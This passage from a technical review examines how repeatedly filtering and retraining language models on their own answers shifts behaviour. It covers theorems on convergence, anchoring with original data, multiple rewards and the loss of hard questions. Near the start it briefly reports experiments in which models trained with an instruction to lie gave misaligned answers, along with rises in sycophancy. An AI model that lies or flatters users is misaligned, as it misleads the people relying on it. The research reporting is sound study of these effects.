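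| Model and filter | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no words starting with "a" | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, short answers with no words starting with "s" | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, short answers with no words starting with "s" | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no words starting with "a" | about 12% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer answers without "was" | 2.3% | 11.5% |

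Training on their own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but it helped Qwen3-32B under only one of three filters. Pass rates may explain part of this, because a stricter filter leaves data that are less typical of the model, even when the model wrote every answer. The filter that helped accepted 45% of Qwen's answers, compared with 22% for the rule against words starting with "a".

Dubiński and colleagues also ranked answers from five models by how probable they were under the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable set and 8.7% after training on the fourth most probable. This pattern depended on including the instruction to lie in the training data. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was between 18% and 25% for every set. They sampled all the answers before training and didn't test RL, so the experiment compares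 sources of fixed data rather than fixed data with answers sampled during training. The increases in sycophancy that Africa and Mani found likewise came from methods that mostly trained models on their own answers.

Some direct evidence suggests that distance from the starting model matters for safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school maths. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less. The type of safety training also mattered in Mistral, a small open model. Training that put more weight on the worst answers left it safer after later fine-tuning than ordinary GRPO did, even at small divergences.

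RL also weakened safety when Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make their safety-trained models more helpful. The versions that gained slightly more helpfulness lost more safety. Sampling from the current model didn't prevent this, probably because some answers that earned a high helpfulness reward were ones the safety training had taught the model to avoid.

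## What happens when a model is filtered and retrained repeatedly?

A mild bias in a filter can nearly eliminate a kind of answer over several rounds, because each new pool comes from a model trained on the answers the filter kept in the last round. Researchers have proved that, under idealised conditions, only the highest-scoring answers eventually remain. A steady supply of original data stops the loss partway, and selecting with several different reward functions can too. There are fewer experiments on language models, and most run for only a few rounds. They mainly show that answers to hard questions become scarce in the training data.

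### One bias over ten rounds

Take the earlier pool in which 30% of answers are hedged, and a filter that keeps 40% of the hedged answers and 60% of the direct ones. Suppose each new model reproduces the kept mix exactly and the pass rates never change. The odds of a hedge then fall by a third each round:

odds after t rounds = (0.30/0.70) × (2/3)^t

Hedged answers fall to 5.3% after five rounds and 0.7% after ten. The table compares this with three ways of using the original answers.

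| Rounds | Filtered answers only | 10% original data each round | 50% original data each round | Keep all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 10.6% | 23.6% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 16.8% |

If half of each round's data comes from the original mix, a hedged share of h in one round becomes 0.15 + h/(3 − h) in the next. The share settles near 23.5%, where the original data adds back as many hedges as the filter removes.

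Many developers restart training from the base model each round to avoid overfitting. Restarting doesn't stop the decline in the example, because the data carries the bias from one round to the next. Sampling every pool from the original model would stop it.

Repetition without a filter is much less harmful. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on its predecessor's unfiltered answers. Under SFT, the traits mostly persisted or faded. The few increases were sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the initial dataset had 24 examples but faded when it had 26.

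With DPO, by contrast, some traits grew steadily over repeated cycles. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred to the initial model's and continued training from the latest model. The traits probably grew because the preferred answers showed more of them, so every cycle reinforced them. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this.

### What repeated selection converges to

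Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a general version of this loop. In each round, the model writes K candidates, and users pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This is soft best-of-n with λ = 1. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen answers exactly. When K is large, the update is

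p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) e^{r(y)} / E_{p_t}[e^r]

Over t rounds, this multiplies an answer's original probability by e^{t r(y)}, before normalising. KL-regularised RL with β = 1/t gives the same distribution, so repeating a mild selection is like weakening the KL penalty. In the earlier example where readers split 60–40, the probability of the minority answer B falls from 50% to 40% after one round and to 1.7% after ten.

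The main result assumes a fixed reward with an upper limit r*, and a starting model that sometimes produces answers at or arbitrarily close to that limit. For any K of at least 2,

E_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] ≥ E_{p_t}[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_{p_t}[e^r] / e^{r*}

The average of e^r therefore rises whenever the answers' rewards differ. It can't exceed e^{r*}, so the increases must shrink toward zero, and the variance shrinks with them. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average converges to e^{r*} and the variance to zero.

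Zero variance in *reward* means that all the remaining answers score the same, but several different answers can remain. If the starting model gives some probability to the top-scoring answers, repeated filtering and retraining converges to those answers in their original relative proportions. For example, if three answers tie for the top score and make up 20%, 10% and 10% of the original pool, they end up with 50%, 25% and 25%.

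How often answers tie depends on the filter. A verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so all of them can survive repeated filtering. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, but near-ties can last a long time under selection this weak. With a reward gap of 0.01, the odds between two answers change by about 1% per round, so a hundredfold change takes about 460 rounds.

Ordinary best-of-n reduces B's share much faster. One round of best-of-8 leaves B with 0.4%, less than it has after ten rounds of gentle selection. Bu and colleagues showed that a tie on one prompt doesn't protect a rare *method* used across many prompts.

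### Original data as an anchor

Ferbach and colleagues also study a loop that adds reference data in a constant proportion each round. The reference data can be human-made or come from the starting model. The average of e^r still ends up above its starting value, but the model can't move arbitrarily far from the reference. With λ parts of selected data to one part of reference data, and λ below 1/(K − 1), they prove that

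KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

The theorem limits the KL divergence only when selected answers make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates users choose from. With four candidates and selected answers at 10% of the data, the divergence stays below 0.41. At 25% or more, the theorem gives no limit.

If a fixed fraction of every round's data comes from the reference, each answer keeps at least that fraction of its reference share, however harsh the filter. For example, when half the data comes from the reference, hedges that make up 30% of the reference can't fall below 15%.

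Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They selected images using a reward based on how confident a classifier was about the class, whichever class it was. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly uneven. When real images made up two thirds of the data, the shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

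Keeping old data is weaker protection if the amount of filtered data keeps growing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* analyses a loop that adds a new filtered batch each round and never discards anything. If the filter always favours data near one fixed target, the variance still shrinks to zero, following a power law in the number of rounds. If each batch is the same size as the original data, the original data make up only 1/(t + 1) of the set after t rounds. In the hedging example, the share would be about 9% after 100 rounds and still falling.

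The proof assumes bell-shaped data, but simulations with other distributions gave similar results. After 200 rounds, the spread was 95% to 104% of its original value when data accumulated without a filter, and 1.5% to 14% when data accumulated with a filter. Larger batches didn't prevent the loss.

The same paper includes a small language test in which Llama 2 7B trained repeatedly on its own news summaries. The filter scored each summary by its word overlap with reference summaries, all of which came from technology articles. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, so the filter caused harm beyond that of repeated training alone. The gap appeared in the early rounds.

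### Selecting with several reward functions

A single score fitted to everyone's preferences can leave a minority with little influence, and repetition makes this worse. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, keep the preferences separate. For each selection, the process uses reward r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update becomes

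p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) [q e^{r₁(y)} / E_{p_t}[e^{r₁}] + (1 − q) e^{r₂(y)} / E_{p_t}[e^{r₂}]]

When an answer that r₂ scores highly becomes rare, it gets a larger boost each time r₂ is used for selection, because the average in the denominator has fallen. This can prevent a minority answer from disappearing, even without any original data.

Suppose 70% of selections use the majority's reward and 30% use the minority's. The two groups favour different answers, and their preferences are equally strong. Solving the update for a stable mix gives these long-run shares.

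| How often each group prefers its own favourite | Share of the minority's favourite |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 91% | 26% |
| Always | 30% |

With one reward fitted to everyone's choices, the minority's favourite answer would disappear in every row. With separate rewards, it survives if each group prefers its own favourite more than 70% of the time. This threshold equals the majority's share of selections, so a smaller minority needs stronger preferences to keep its favourite.

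The theorems extend this to regions of many high-scoring answers. They require that the two groups' favoured regions don't overlap, that the starting model produces answers in both, and that all other answers keep losing share. If each reward also gives low enough scores to the other group's region, neither region disappears. For example, if q = 0.3 and each reward gives the other group's region at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own group's region, the first region's long-run share stays between 22% and 33%. This share approaches q as the two groups' preferences become more distinct.

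In that limit, the split also satisfies a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties. The split is fair only relative to the chosen weights. Someone has to decide how often each reward is used for selection, and a group without a reward function gets no protection.

The condition on other answers is strict because it can rule out a compromise that both groups like fairly well. In a simulation where the two favourites were close together, the model collapsed towards a compromise. Even if both regions survive, the answers within each can become less varied.

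In experiments on CIFAR-10, mixing rewards preserved diversity much better when the rewards were used equally often. Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the class mix after repeated selection. It was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two used equally often and 1.69 with five. With two rewards used 70% and 30% of the time, it was only 0.04. A lasting 70–30 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the less-used reward had almost no lasting effect. This result is far from the theory's best case and suggests that mixing rewards may not protect a small minority.

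A small language test trained GPT-2 with two preferred response lengths. Response lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart. Length is easy to measure, but the result doesn't show that the method would preserve opinions or dialects.

### When the filter works against users

The theorems above describe what happens to the filter's own reward, which may differ from what users want. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which some of the people selecting answers are malicious and follow another reward, r̃. They prove lower and upper bounds on the change in the average of users' reward, r, each round. Both bounds contain the covariance between e^r and e^{r̃}.

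Users' average reward keeps rising despite the interference if the two rewards are positively correlated, but it may fall or fluctuate if they are negatively correlated. The algebra doesn't depend on motives, so it also applies when a biased judge model makes some of the selections. For example, if a judge scores confident guesses higher than honest doubt on questions where users want the doubt, users' average reward on those questions could fall or fluctuate.

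Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence. In their image experiments, it pulled the model back towards the real data but not towards what users preferred. Adding real data may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to keep the original mix of views, but it won't correct a filter that selects the wrong answers.

### Hard questions become scarce

Repeated filtering can also change which questions the model practises on, because easy questions supply more correct answers than hard ones.

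In an early study of repeated filtering and retraining, *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained four open models on maths problems for four rounds, restarting from the base model each time. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. The models' own correct answers were shorter than those in the original training set and covered fewer hard problems.

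They then tried to recover the hard problems, defined as those the model solved less than half the time. One approach was to make many more attempts. Another, guided sampling, gave the model help, such as the final answer or the first steps of a reference solution. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Sampling method | Total attempts | Problems solved | Average accuracy on the three training tasks |
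|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts per problem | 240,000 | 52.6% | 21.5% |
| Up to 64 on hard problems | 1,110,000 | 77.1% | 23.7% |
| Up to 128 on hard problems | 1,670,000 | 80.7% | 23.8% |
| Final answer as a hint | 370,000 | 99.0% | 23.4% |
| First steps as a hint | 380,000 | 82.0% | 25.9% |

Giving the model the first steps worked best here and used less than a quarter of the compute of 128 attempts. Giving it the final answer recovered nearly every problem but improved accuracy less, so covering more problems isn't enough to get the largest gain. A model given the answer may write reasoning that wouldn't have led to it.

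Ding and colleagues' comparison of the models' data with the original data doesn't show whether the imbalance grew from round to round. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tracked the imbalance over five rounds in a model that reasons about images and text. Questions that the model always got right took up a growing share of the kept data, while those it got right only a quarter of the time were gradually squeezed out.

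That pattern alone doesn't prove harm, because a model that was simply improving would also move questions from the second group to the first. The change in response length is more worrying. Responses to the hardest questions were the longest in the first round and the shortest by the fifth, after falling 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens. Sampling more attempts per question at the start didn't fix this. A model trained with 16 attempts per question led one trained with 4 by 3.9 points after the first round but trailed it by 0.4 points after the fifth.

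Simple rebalancing helped a little. With eight attempts per question, ordinary filtering gave a final accuracy of 42.8% on the main test. Accuracy was 44.7% when Guo and colleagues kept at most four answers per question, and 45.7% when they repeated the scarce answers until every question appeared equally often. More complicated resampling reached at most 45.8%.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in a more recent language-model test, but measured it for only one round. In *Better, Faster*, they had Qwen2.5 models attempt each medical exam question ten times. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions, and most of the kept examples came from easy questions.

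Their remedy reuses failed attempts. If the reasoning reaches the right answer and then abandons it, the method cuts the text there and prompts the model to answer immediately. This takes less compute than starting again, but it can't help with questions where the right answer never appears. On multiple-choice questions, it could also keep a lucky guess, because it searches the reasoning for the correct option.

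Question difficulty also matters. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) tested question sets on which the model initially scored between 6% and 78%. Over repeated rounds, test accuracy declined when the questions were too easy, and became unstable or collapsed when they were too hard. In both the paper's theory and its experiments, moderately difficult questions worked best.

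Filtering can push the data towards hard prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trains a multimodal model on corrections to its own drafts, and a critic skips drafts that are already satisfactory. Gains were concentrated on prompts with low initial scores, while scores on easier prompts fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. Some of this contrast would appear without any filter, because low initial scores leave more room to improve and are partly due to chance.

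### How real pipelines differ from the theorems

Real pipelines usually run far fewer rounds than the theorems cover. DeepSeek's recipe for R1 built one large filtered dataset between two stages of RL, so we can infer little about it from a limit after infinitely many rounds. The RAFT experiments ran for more than a hundred iterations, but each iteration used only about a thousand prompts and was a much smaller step than a full round of retraining.

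The theorems also assume that each model learns its data perfectly. When models don't fully match the filtered distribution, as in the best-of-n experiments by Gui and colleagues, the drift is slower. Finite samples can speed up the drift, because once hedges are rare, a small batch may contain none.

Pass rates can change as the model improves, even with the same filter. If the filter in the hedging example is a verifier, its pass rates are the model's accuracy. If later training raised accuracy to 90% for direct answers and 80% for hedged ones, the odds of a hedge would fall by 11% per round instead of a third.

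New prompts help most when the loss is confined to particular questions. A developer can add harder prompts as the model masters the old ones. But a general habit, such as never expressing doubt, would probably carry over to the new prompts.

When the filter is retrained between rounds, the effects of the successive filters multiply. If the biased filter cuts hedged answers from 30% to 11.3% over three rounds and a neutral filter then replaces it, the share stays at 11.3%. Restoring it to 30% through selection would take three rounds of an equally strong bias towards hedged answers, and would work only if the model still wrote some. The new filter also may not be neutral. If its training comparisons come from the narrowed model, they will contain few hedged answers for it to learn from.
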